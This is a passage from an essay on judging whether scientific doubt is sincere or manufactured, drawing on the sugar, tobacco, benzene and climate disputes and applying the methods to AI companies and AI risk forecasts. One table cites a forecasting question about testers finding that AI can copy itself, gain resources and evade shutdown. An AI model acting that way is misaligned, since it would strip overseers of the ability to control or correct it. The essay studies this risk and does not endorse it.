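Around 1970, a sugar industry foundation stopped paying for a rat experiment at the University of Birmingham after early results linked sugar to raised blood fats and possibly to bladder cancer. The results were never published. When historians uncovered the project in 2017, the industry's trade association said the experiment had been late and over budget. That could be true, but a sponsor that habitually stopped only unwelcome projects would probably give the same reason.

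The best defence is to compare the studies a campaign cites with a full list. In 2004 a review funded by the American Plastics Council found the evidence on low doses of bisphenol A weak, based on 19 studies. Vom Saal and Hughes found 115. The review came out after a delay of two and a half years, which may explain part of the gap, but a reader who saw only the review would not have known how many studies were missing. Readers can also check public registers for drug trials that started but never reported results.

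### Accurate research that distracts

Industrial distraction means funding or promoting sound research on one cause of a problem to draw attention away from another. Cigarette companies, for example, paid for research on heredity and viruses as causes of cancer, and both can cause it.

Sound evidence about one suspected cause can mislead even a careful reader about another. Suppose that heart disease is rising, that only fat or sugar could be to blame, and that a reader starts by giving each an independent, even chance of being a cause. There are four equally likely possibilities: both, fat alone, sugar alone or neither. The rise in disease rules out "neither", so sugar is a cause in two of the remaining three. The reader then sees conclusive evidence that fat is a cause. This rules out "sugar alone" and lowers the chance that sugar is a cause from two in three to one in two. If sugar is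 in fact a cause, the reader is now further from the truth about sugar, despite having reasoned correctly from true evidence.

The best-known example is the sugar industry's support for research on fat. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation commissioned a $6,500 review from nutrition researchers at Harvard. *The New England Journal of Medicine* published it in 1967. The researchers blamed fat and cholesterol for heart disease, played down the evidence against sugar, and did not disclose the foundation's funding. In 2016 Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz reported, from internal documents, that the foundation had set the review's aim, supplied articles for it and seen drafts.

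David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer challenged this account in *Science* in 2018. They argued that scientists in the 1960s routinely took industry money without disclosing it, and that the case against fat already had strong support among researchers without the sugar industry's encouragement. On this view, Kearns and her colleagues had judged the past by present standards and mistaken normal practice for a conspiracy.

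The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Harvard researchers may have believed everything they wrote, and the foundation may have chosen them for that reason. Kearns and her colleagues also argued that the researchers held studies of sugar to a stricter standard than studies of fat in their 1967 review. That charge is the easiest to test, because anyone can still read the review and the studies it covers.

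It is much harder to tell whether the money changed the course of nutrition science, because we don't know what researchers would have studied without it, and a single review was a small part of a large literature.

A reader can spot distraction by asking whether the research bears on the disputed claim. Even good research on something else doesn't answer a question about a company's own product. For example, evidence that fat causes heart disease doesn't show that sugar is harmless.

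### Industry ties in AI research

In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They read the public CVs of professors who worked on AI at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among those whose funding they could determine, more than half had received money from a large technology company. The share was higher when they included past jobs and internships.

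Later counts covered whole fields. Two were published in 2023. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues examined about 78,000 papers on language processing, the field behind chatbots. Industry's presence among the authors was steady for years, then grew by 180 percent between 2017 and 2022. A few companies accounted for most of it. These figures predate most of the recent AI boom, so the shares are probably higher today.

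When ties are this common, a tie alone doesn't show which researchers to suspect. The counts also group an engineer who once had a summer job at Google and now works on translation with someone who advises governments on regulation with a company's money. None of the counts compares what researchers with and without ties conclude about AI risk, so they provide no equivalent of Cochrane's 1.27.

Such a comparison would be harder to make for AI than for medicine. A drug company plainly wants its drug to look good, but an AI company can gain from alarm as well as from reassurance. Philanthropists who worry about AI risk also fund much of the research on AI safety.

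The mechanisms are easier to apply to AI than the counts. Academics who want to study the most advanced models often need a company's permission or free computing time, so companies can choose whom to support, and a CV may not list such help. A company can also publish the safety tests its model passed and withhold the others. Carrier's test applies here too. If a company concludes that a model can't do something dangerous, a reader can ask whether the testers tried hard enough to find out if it could.

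## Following claims over time as evidence arrives

The most direct test for sincere uncertainty is to wait for new evidence and see what the speaker does. That can take years, but in older disputes anyone can look up what people said as the evidence came in.

### How far a fair person should move

Suppose someone gives a harm a 10 percent chance of being real, and accepts that each new study's result is three times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of three). A 10 percent chance means odds of 1 to 9, and each study multiplies the first number by three. The odds become 3 to 9 after the first study, then 9 to 9, 27 to 9 and 81 to 9.

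| Independent studies so far | Someone who starts at 10% | Someone who starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3% |
| 2 | 50% | 8% |
| 3 | 75% | 21% |
| 4 | 90% | 45% |

Both people gave every study the same weight, yet after four studies one is fairly sure of the harm and the other still thinks it slightly less likely than not. So continued disagreement doesn't prove whether anyone is honest. But the gap shrinks, and two more such studies would make the second person 88 percent sure of the harm.

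People can also disagree about the studies. If all four share one flaw, they may provide little more evidence than a single study, and someone who started at 10 percent could reasonably end near 25 percent. A critic who also started at 10 percent, but thinks each result is only 1.5 times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't, should end at 36 percent.

Not moving at all is harder to justify. To stay at 10 percent, a person has to believe that each result was equally likely with or without the harm, which means the studies gave no evidence about it. That is true of some studies, such as the bisphenol A tests on insensitive rats. But a person who asked for a particular study has implied that its result would matter.

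New evidence should be able to move a belief in either direction. Suppose an experiment would come out positive 60 percent of the time if the harm is real and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. Someone who thinks the harm is 10 percent likely should move to 25 percent after a positive result and to about 5 percent after a negative one. Anyone who would worry less after a negative result has to worry more after a positive one. Likewise, someone who is 90 percent sure of the harm should drop to about 82 percent after a negative result.

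### Building a timeline

Few people state their beliefs as percentages, so an outsider has to judge movement from what they say.

1. Pick one speaker and one narrow claim, and copy the claim out with its date.
2. Write down what evidence the speaker said was missing. If they only asked for "more research", write that down.
3. Find out when somebody published that evidence. Include results that favoured the speaker.
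4. Record the speaker's next statement on the subject. They may accept the result, sound less sure, name a specific flaw, ask for something different or ignore it.
5. Check whether the old objection turns up again later.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. Someone who knows how the dispute ended tends to list only the studies that supported the eventual conclusion, which makes every doubter look stubborn. The method also works for promises, including safety pledges that AI companies have since weakened.

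### The cigarette companies from 1954 to 1999

In their 1954 advertisement, the tobacco companies questioned the statistics on smoking. Most of the evidence then came from asking lung cancer patients how much they had smoked, and sick people may remember their habits differently from healthy ones. Researchers dealt with this by recording people's habits first and counting deaths later. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill followed 40,701 British doctors. In the first four and a half years, lung cancer killed 84 of the men aged 35 and over. The yearly death rate from the disease was 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers and 166 among the heaviest smokers. Two American teams found the same pattern in similar studies.

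| What the companies said was missing | What arrived | What the companies said next |
|---|---|---|
| Valid statistics (1954) | Studies that followed smokers and non-smokers over time (1950s) | There is "not one shred of conclusive evidence" (1957) |
| A cancer-causing agent in smoke (1955) | The Surgeon General's report of benzpyrene in smoke (1957) | Scientists have "generally concluded" that it cannot cause cancer in smokers (1957) |
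| More research (1963) | The Surgeon General's report on smoking and health (1964) | It "is not final chapter" (1964), and the question is still open (1965) |
| An animal with lung cancer from smoking (before 1970) | Lung cancer in 12 of 86 dogs (1970) | It is "impossible" to draw conclusions from dogs in "stressful" conditions (1970) |
| An explanation of how a cell becomes cancerous | Evidence of damage to a gene that prevents cancer (1996) | The findings are "interesting but preliminary" (1996) |

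The second row began with a television interview in which Clarence Cook Little said that if researchers found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, the finding would become public immediately and efforts to remove the agent would follow. Two years later, the companies' research committee issued a press release disputing the report on benzpyrene. By then Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had already written in an internal report that it was "well established" that smoke contained several chemicals from the same family as benzpyrene.

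The third reply came from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade group, whose president also called for research. It appears among the 1964 New York Times headlines collected in *Blowing Smoke*, by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society.

Before the dog experiment, the tobacco industry had relied on the fact that nobody had given an animal human-type lung cancer by making it smoke, according to TIME's *Medicine*. Mother Jones reports that the Tobacco Institute first appealed to animal lovers and then called the findings irrelevant to human smokers. The institute had some reason for doubt, because earlier experiments on large and small animals had failed to produce cancer, as SourceWatch's *Smoking beagles* points out. But if the companies counted those failures as evidence that cigarettes were safe, they should also have counted the dog experiment as evidence of harm.

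The 1996 evidence concerned the same chemical as the 1957 press release, now usually called benzo[a]pyrene. Denissenko, Pao and colleagues (1996), in *Preferential Formation of Benzo[a]pyrene Adducts at Lung Cancer Mutational Hotspots in P53*, reported that a form of it attaches to the p53 gene mostly at the spots where lung cancers tend to have mutations. Frank (1996), in *Study burns tobacco stocks*, quotes Reynolds's reply. Brown & Williamson replied that the chemical is also in soil, car exhaust and barbecue smoke, and that cigarettes contain too little of it to cause cancer in laboratory animals (Arthur and Carlin, 1996, *Smoking and cancer link proved at last*). But the study of British doctors had already shown that non-smokers, who also breathe exhaust and barbecue smoke, rarely died of lung cancer.

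Several of these replies were reasonable on their own, since one experiment on cells probably is preliminary, but the sequence is much harder to defend. Suppose a company had given the link a 1 percent chance in 1954 and then used a likelihood ratio of only three for each new line of evidence. Counting the three follow-up studies, the benzpyrene finding and the dogs, it should have reached 71 percent by 1970, and the gene study would have raised that to 88 percent. The 1964 report doesn't count because it reviewed existing research. But in 1971 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, said on television that "we do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous", and in 1998 a later chairman, Geoffrey Bible, said he didn't know whether anyone had died from smoking.

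People inside the industry did revise their views. In 1959 Rodgman saw a "distinct possibility" that chemicals in smoke would cause cancer in people. By 1962 he called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". A year later, Reynolds told a schoolteacher that medical science had not established a direct causal link between smoking and any human disease.

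At least one tobacco company publicly changed its position. TIME's *TOBACCO* quotes Patrick O'Neil-Dunne, technical director of the British firm Rothmans, saying that the statistical evidence "can no longer be refuted". Admitting this also suited Rothmans, which was promoting its own filter cigarette at its competitors' expense.

The American companies had a legal reason not to change their position. According to *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, the companies typically told courts that smoking did not cause disease and that smokers had accepted its known risks. A lawyer for British American Tobacco called this a "tightrope policy", under which no US manufacturer could call smoking either bad or good for people. The companies' refusal to change their position is therefore poor evidence of what their executives believed, but better evidence of manufactured doubt, because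 the position protected them in court whatever researchers found.

In an internal memo from 1972, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, wrote that the industry's strategy for nearly twenty years had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He wanted to give the public more alternatives to believe in, including that smokers differ from non-smokers in ways that could explain their illnesses, and that many factors contribute to those illnesses. The second could keep an argument going indefinitely, since researchers can always find another factor.

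In October 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer. Four months later, a letter to the US securities regulator on the company's behalf denied that this was an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

### Richard Muller's reversal

Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, doubted that the world was warming because he saw problems in earlier temperature studies. *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (Muller, 2012) describes how he and his daughter Elizabeth founded the Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature project to check. The team addressed the sceptics' objections one by one. They repeated the analysis with only rural stations to rule out the effect of heat from cities. They used nearly every available station, where earlier groups had used fewer than a fifth, and analysed good and poor stations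 separately. They also automated the processing so that nobody could adjust the data by hand.

None of the suspected problems had biased the result much. In 2011 Muller concluded that the warming was real and that earlier estimates of its rate were correct. In 2012 he added that humans were almost entirely the cause. Occidental College notes that he had received research money from Charles Koch, a billionaire known for funding climate sceptics, so his conclusion was also not the one a cynic would have expected from his funding.

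Muller remained doubtful about much else, including the link between climate change and severe weather and the objectivity of some of his colleagues, according to KQED's *Richard Muller* (2012). These doubts aren't a sign of bad faith, because evidence that the planet has warmed doesn't settle whether hurricanes have become more frequent.

Muller is an imperfect model. He was late, since the IPCC had reached much the same conclusion in 2001, and he may then have gone too far. His team compared the temperature curve with solar activity, world population and some simple mathematical curves, and found that carbon dioxide fitted best. Muller granted that a good fit doesn't prove causation, but he still drew a stronger conclusion than the IPCC had. However, he tested his original objections and then dropped them in public, which the cigarette companies never did with theirs. He also told other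 sceptics that they would need an explanation that fits the data at least as well as carbon dioxide does.

### Demands for impossible proof

No number of studies would make anyone 100 percent confident. After ten studies, the person who started at 10 percent would be above 99.9 percent and could still truthfully say that the harm was unproven.

Scientists can show that a hypothesis is false, but they can't strictly prove one true, and most of their findings are matters of probability. An agency that agrees to wait for proof may therefore wait forever. Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008) argue in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* that this makes the demand for certainty an effective political tactic. They accept that some people who ask for proof have misunderstood science, so the demand alone doesn't show that someone is using the tactic.

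*SCAMming environmental policy*, a shorter essay by Freudenburg, compares two decisions that US agencies made a day apart in December 2004. A federal task force "could not be sure" that prescription drugs from Canada would be safe, so it recommended that importing them stay illegal. The Forest Service could not be sure that logging would harm the environment, so it dropped a requirement to study the environmental effects of its forest plans. One treated uncertainty as a reason to forbid an activity, and the other treated it as a reason to allow one. Inductive risk could justify both choices, but an agency or company that relies on it should be able to say what harm each possible mistake would do. If its standard of proof always suits its interests, those interests probably explain the standard.

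Some demands for evidence are impossible to meet for a more practical reason. In 1957 Little wrote that the tobacco industry would support research until "direct experimental evidence" proved or disproved the charges against smoking. In a 1960 court case he rejected animal experiments because he thought they were relevant only to animals. Since such experiments could not be done on people, this left no experiment that could provide the evidence he demanded. He also testified that his committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that it caused cancer.

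A demand to know the mechanism is more reasonable, because a known mechanism makes a cause more believable. But requiring one before acting can cause long delays. According to Project Syndicate, John Snow mapped the homes of cholera victims in London in 1854, traced the outbreak to one water pump and recommended removing its handle. Officials who insisted on identifying the bacterium first might have waited another 30 years. In the case of smoking, 42 years passed between the companies' advertisement and the gene study.

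### How the timeline can mislead

Sincere people can also refuse to change their minds as evidence arrives. Joseph Weber kept defending his gravitational-wave detectors long after other physicists had rejected his claims, and no industry was paying him to do it. Such a refusal is a reason to trust a speaker's doubt less, but it isn't evidence of an organized campaign unless someone with a stake in the doubt keeps promoting it.

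A fair critic may also raise a new objection after every study, because every study has new faults. But they will usually admit that the old objection has lost its force and sound a little less doubtful than before. They will also raise the new objection against studies whose results they like. Both signs are easier to check if the critic said beforehand what would change their mind, as people on both sides did in an adversarial collaboration (a study that opponents design together) on AI risk.

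A campaign can also concede just enough to make its next position defensible. In October 1997, Philip Morris told a Senate committee that cigarettes were addictive "under some definitions", while insisting that a proper definition had to include intoxication. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* attributes the change of tactics to lost lawsuits and falling public support, not to new evidence about nicotine.

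In *Tobacco manufacturers' defence against plaintiffs' claims of cancer causation*, Milberger, Davis and colleagues traced the same kind of retreat through transcripts from 34 lawsuits, nearly all from 1986 to 2003. As companies began to admit publicly that smoking causes disease, their lawyers argued less often that the link was unproven and more often that the plaintiff had other risk factors or had freely chosen to smoke. Milberger and colleagues summarized the new position as accepting that smoking causes lung cancer but denying that it had done so in the people suing.

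That is a little unfair, and several of them had worked as expert witnesses in tobacco cases or for law firms suing the companies. Whether smoking causes lung cancer and whether it caused one person's cancer are different questions, and a lawyer can honestly concede the first and contest the second. But the companies kept denying responsibility after giving up their main reason for denying it. A timeline should therefore have a column for what the speaker wants done. If that stays the same while the reasons for it change, the speaker probably didn't base it on the evidence.

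### When scientists start to overstate their own doubt

A timeline compares a speaker with the experts, but a long campaign can affect the experts too. Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015), in *Seepage*, argue that climate scientists have absorbed some of the doubt they were rebutting. They suggest three psychological reasons:

- Scientists whom critics call alarmists may understate a risk to avoid confirming the label (stereotype threat).
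- If a minority is loud enough, people who disagree with it can come to think that they are the minority (pluralistic ignorance).
- People tend to think that propaganda influences others more than themselves, so they don't guard against it (the third-person effect).

Their example is the "hiatus", a supposed pause in global warming. Sceptics publicised it, and climate scientists then began to discuss it under that name. Muller, the former sceptic, had written in 2012 that the flattening wasn't statistically significant.

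The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Psychologists have observed these effects in other settings, but that doesn't show the effects changed what climate scientists wrote. Scientists also had an ordinary reason to study a few years of slower warming, since they want to understand how temperatures vary from year to year. *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, a post on Shaping Tomorrow's World, where Lewandowsky writes, includes a climate scientist's comment that the results struck a chord and a reply to a long critique by Richard Betts of the UK Met Office.

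If seepage does happen, the campaign may be partly responsible for cautious wording in an assessment report, and can then quote that report as independent support. An outsider can reduce this problem by dating the evidence from the measurements as well as from scientists' descriptions of them. But attributing every cautious statement to seepage would be a mistake, because then nothing scientists said could count as evidence against the danger.

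## Asking what would settle the question

Anyone can ask a doubter today what evidence would end the doubt, whereas a timeline can take years to fill in. The usual answer is "more research", which is weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose nine in ten sincere sceptics and nine in ten campaigners ask for more research. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so an outsider can't use the request to distinguish between them.

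A request for more research is never wrong. "All scientific work is incomplete," Austin Bradford Hill told the Royal Society of Medicine in 1965, in a passage that Michaels quotes in Nieman Reports. Hill added that this does not free anyone to ignore what they already know, or to put off action that this knowledge seems to require. An outsider learns more from the details of the research a doubter proposes than from the request itself.

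### The tobacco companies' research council

The cigarette companies' 1954 committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, paid for real science, as the companies had promised. But by Clarence Cook Little's own account in 1960, it had not studied tobacco smoke. The companies could therefore truthfully say they were funding cancer research without finding out whether their own product caused the disease. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the companies' strategy was to amplify sceptics by funding science and to create controversy among scientists.

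In 1957 a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt". *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* recounts how, two years later, a group of leading epidemiologists and statisticians answered the critics in detail. The group agreed that there was more to learn, but called the doctrine of waiting for the last possible piece of evidence "a novel one for science".

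In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in the US government's suit, finding that the council had served as a public relations apparatus for denying the harms of smoking. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* reprints her finding that the industry's lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake". She also found that the companies "suppressed research", according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. The council had already dissolved, as a 1998 legal settlement required. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes that Kessler barred the companies from re-creating it in form or function.

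Kessler had decades of internal documents, while a newspaper reader in 1957 had only the companies' promise of research. But that reader could have noticed that the companies never said which result would make them change course, or when they expected it.

### Five questions about a proposed test

1. Does the speaker name an observation that would change their mind?
2. Do they give a date?
3. Can anyone run the test?
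4. Do they give up control of the result, by opening their data, paying for independent work or agreeing in advance to accept the outcome?
5. Do they oppose the very measures that would gather the evidence?

The first question catches some proposals that sound specific. In the dispute over beryllium limits, scientists working for the industry published papers on what was still unknown. Perhaps the size, surface area or number of the particles mattered more than people had thought, or perhaps exposure through the skin did. These were reasonable things to study. But as Michaels tells it in Nieman Reports, the same scientists accepted that the existing limit did not protect workers. No answer to their questions could have made that limit safe, so the questions were no reason to keep it. The energy department agreed that more research is always desirable and cut the limit to a tenth of its old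 level anyway. (Michaels was in charge of the new rule, so this is one side's account.)

A missing date is less serious, because honest researchers often can't say how long a study will take. But they can usually say what they would advise in the meantime, and a speaker who gives neither a date nor interim advice is asking for an open-ended delay.

The third question is whether the evidence a doubter demands could be obtained in practice. Little demanded direct experimental evidence on smoking, which could not be obtained because he accepted no experiment that anyone could run.

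Anyone who expects a bad result has a reason to keep control of the research, so the fourth question is useful. In American Educator, Michaels proposes that makers of possibly harmful products be required to pay for the studies but have no say in the research agenda, the investigators, the methods or the reporting. Few companies volunteer for that, and claims of independence need checking. Georgia-Pacific, which faced asbestos lawsuits, funded studies to reduce its liabilities. One author disclosed a grant from the company, but a co-author did not disclose being a Georgia-Pacific employee who worked under the direction of a company lawyer.

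Taking part in someone else's research is a much smaller concession. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that around 1970 the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan its search for a less hazardous cigarette. The institute thought the companies had expertise it lacked. They could help without accepting that their existing cigarettes were hazardous.

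The fifth question is probably the most revealing. A company that calls a harm unmeasured while fighting attempts to measure it helps maintain the uncertainty it cites. The company may have innocent reasons to object, such as cost, privacy or a badly designed rule, so an outsider should check whether it offers another way to get the same evidence. The same applies to AI companies that oppose rules on testing and reporting.

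The table compares the tobacco committee with Richard Muller's temperature project.

| Question | Cigarette companies' committee | Muller's temperature project |
|---|---|---|
| Observation named | "Direct experimental evidence", with no acceptable experiment | Whether the warming survives when the analysis uses only rural stations |
| Date | None | None, but the main results came out by 2012 |
| Test possible | Not on people, and Little rejected animals | Yes, with existing records |
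| Control given up | Little: lawyers helped decide what scientists studied | Some: the team automated the processing so that nobody could adjust the data by hand |
| Opposed to measurement | Yes: Kessler found that the companies suppressed research | No: he did the measuring himself |

### Opponents who design the test together

An adversarial collaboration is the strongest answer a doubter can give. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Often a neutral umpire makes each side show that it can state the other's view fairly. Both sides then agree, before anyone collects data, which results would move them towards their opponents' view. Someone whose conclusion is fixed has good reason to avoid this, because an opponent would notice if they ignored the result.

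In one example from political psychology, researchers disagreed about how political ideology relates to people's willingness to update their beliefs on evidence. They registered their plans, then tested three rival hypotheses in two studies with 6,181 people (Bowes, 2025).

Even scientists who agree to work with an opponent don't often convert each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had taken part whether they or their adversary had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent reported some change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. One participant objected that scientists' prior beliefs aren't relevant to science. People who agree to such a project are presumably more open-minded than those who refuse, so these figures may overstate how readily scientists in general change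 their beliefs.

Researchers can also agree on a test that doesn't address their main disagreement. In a collaboration on theories of consciousness, the theories differed so much that it was hard to find experiments on which all of them made a prediction. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that the search for common ground can lead researchers to test peripheral predictions instead of the theories' central ones.

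### Sceptics and worried forecasters on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and two experts. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work and also paid for this project, recommended many of them.

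For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. All of them estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The discussions caused little of even this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how policymakers were responding to AI risk, which was getting much more attention after the release of GPT-4.

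Rosenberg and colleagues don't think misunderstanding explains the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 ideas for events that might change people's minds, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. They turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened. These are the medians for some of the most informative questions:

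| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
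| Superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
| Major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants would take such a change as a sign of persuasive new evidence. That is sensible, but it is a disappointing answer to "what would change your mind?" because it leaves out what the evidence would be.

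The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find all three abilities by the end of 2030. One typical pair began 22.7 percentage points apart, with the sceptic at 0.2 percent and the worried participant at 22.9. If testers found the abilities, the worried participant would rise to 30.5 percent and the sceptic would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they didn't, the worried participant would fall to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Weighted by how likely the pair thought each outcome, the expected gap is only about one point smaller than at the start, a reduction that Rosenberg and colleagues put at roughly 5 percent.

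The groups agreed on more than a reader might guess from these numbers. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause severe harm, such as a huge fall in population or well-being, within the next thousand years. The median worried participant gave 40 percent. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

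Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics expected the world to change slowly and wanted real demonstrations. One commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there are no past examples. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that a long argument is probably weak if it can't persuade good forecasters. The same commenter added that AI safety researchers have more at stake in believing it.

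The project suggests that informed people can disagree enormously about AI risk and still be sincere, since members of both groups named observations, with dates, that would shift their views. It is weaker evidence about companies and lobbyists, because the organisers chose people who were good at collaborating and no participant was there to defend a product.

### How the forecasts have fared

Most of the questions run until 2030, and some of them bear very little on the dispute. One was whether AI would solve any of a list of famous open problems in mathematics by then. The median sceptic gave this a 20 percent chance and the median worried participant 10 percent, but neither group expected the answer to change its view of the risk much.

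The institute recruited the sceptics from its earlier tournament in 2022, which offers better evidence of how well such people forecast AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated progress in AI. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute reported that superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

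On that question alone, the outcome favours the experts by nearly 4 to 1. Across all 38 questions, neither group earned much more trust than the other, and nobody knows how well accuracy over three years predicts accuracy on forecasts for 2100. The tournament's experts were also a broader group than the worried participants of 2023.

### When the questions mislead

Some sincere doubts can't be decisively tested soon, and for very confident people the reason is partly arithmetic. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it at 1 percent or higher. If they did, their average future estimate would be above 0.1 percent, and they should raise their estimate now. An outsider should therefore ask for an observation that would change the speaker's mind, even if the speaker thinks it very unlikely. The sceptics could name one. They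 gave METR's finding a 1 percent chance, but it would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold.

People can also be wrong about what would change their minds. In one scenario, AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. When the worried participants spent ten minutes considering it, their median estimate of existential risk after such disasters was 37 percent. When they spent about an hour, it was 17 percent, lower than their initial estimate. They also rarely expected new policies to affect their views much, yet three of them gave policy as their reason for becoming less worried. So someone who says a result would change their mind, and then doesn't change it, may have been sincere when they said so.

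A rich company can do well on most of the five questions by paying for a test that is unlikely to find harm. Benzene, a chemical in oil products, causes leukaemia. After US and Chinese scientists found blood disorders in workers whose exposure was within the US legal limit, the American Petroleum Institute raised more than $20 million for its own study. According to internal documents quoted in Nieman Reports, the results should "establish that adherence to current occupational exposure limits" posed no significant risk. Michaels asks how the institute could know this before the study began.

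Expecting a result isn't misconduct, but a sponsor with a preferred answer may choose a study design that can't produce any other. Before the study starts, an outsider can ask which result would count as evidence of harm, whether the study is large enough to detect that harm, and whether the researchers can publish without the sponsor's permission. An AI company that hires outside testers should be able to answer the same questions.

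The petroleum institute had also paid the consulting firm ChemRisk to reanalyse data from an older study, in which government scientists had found that low exposure to benzene raised the risk of leukaemia. According to American Educator, ChemRisk produced much higher estimates of how much benzene the workers had breathed, which made the chemical look dangerous only at high doses. Critics pointed out that such high exposures would have poisoned many of the workers on the job.

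## Combining the indicators into a judgement

The earlier steps will often give an outsider mixed results. For instance, a trade group may have hidden its funding of a study but answered its critics carefully. No single indicator of manufactured doubt is reliable enough to settle whether a controversy is genuine, although Weinel treats one failed test as enough. Likelihood ratios let the outsider combine weak evidence, including evidence in the speaker's favour.

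### A worked example

Suppose a trade group says the dangers of a chemical are unproven, and an outsider initially estimates a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that this doubt is manufactured. For each finding, the outsider multiplies the odds by that finding's likelihood ratio. The ratios here are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance that the doubt is manufactured |
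|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| An undisclosed funding tie | 2 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| Claims that ignore evidence | 3 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| No proposed test | 1.5 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Contradictory internal documents | 8 | 72 to 4 | 95% |

Outsiders rarely see the internal documents during an ongoing dispute, and without them the suspicion still has a nearly one in three chance of being wrong.

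The result also depends heavily on the guesses. If the four ratios were 1.5, 2, 1.2 and 4, the outsider would reach 47 percent without the documents and 78 percent with them. The arithmetic is therefore most useful as a check on intuition. Someone who starts at 20 percent and ends up 95 percent sure is claiming that the evidence is 76 times as likely when the doubt is manufactured as when it isn't, and few collections of public evidence are that strong.

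### Indicators that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the indicators are independent, and they probably aren't. People who have made up their minds tend to ignore unwelcome evidence and also see no need for a test, whether they are stubborn scientists or hired ones. The next table shows a hypothetical set of 100 manufactured doubts and 100 sincere ones.

| Behaviour | Manufactured | Sincere | Likelihood ratio |
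|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores evidence, proposes no test | 54 | 18 | 3 |
| Ignores evidence, proposes a test | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Answers evidence, proposes no test | 21 | 32 | 0.7 |
| Answers evidence, proposes a test | 19 | 48 | 0.4 |

In the worked example, ignoring evidence has a ratio of 3 (60 manufactured doubts against 20 sincere ones) and proposing no test has a ratio of 1.5 (75 against 50). Multiplying these ratios gives 4.5, but the true ratio for the pair is 3, because 54 manufactured doubts and 18 sincere ones show both behaviours. An outsider who already knows that a speaker ignores evidence therefore learns nothing more about the speaker's sincerity from the lack of a proposed test.

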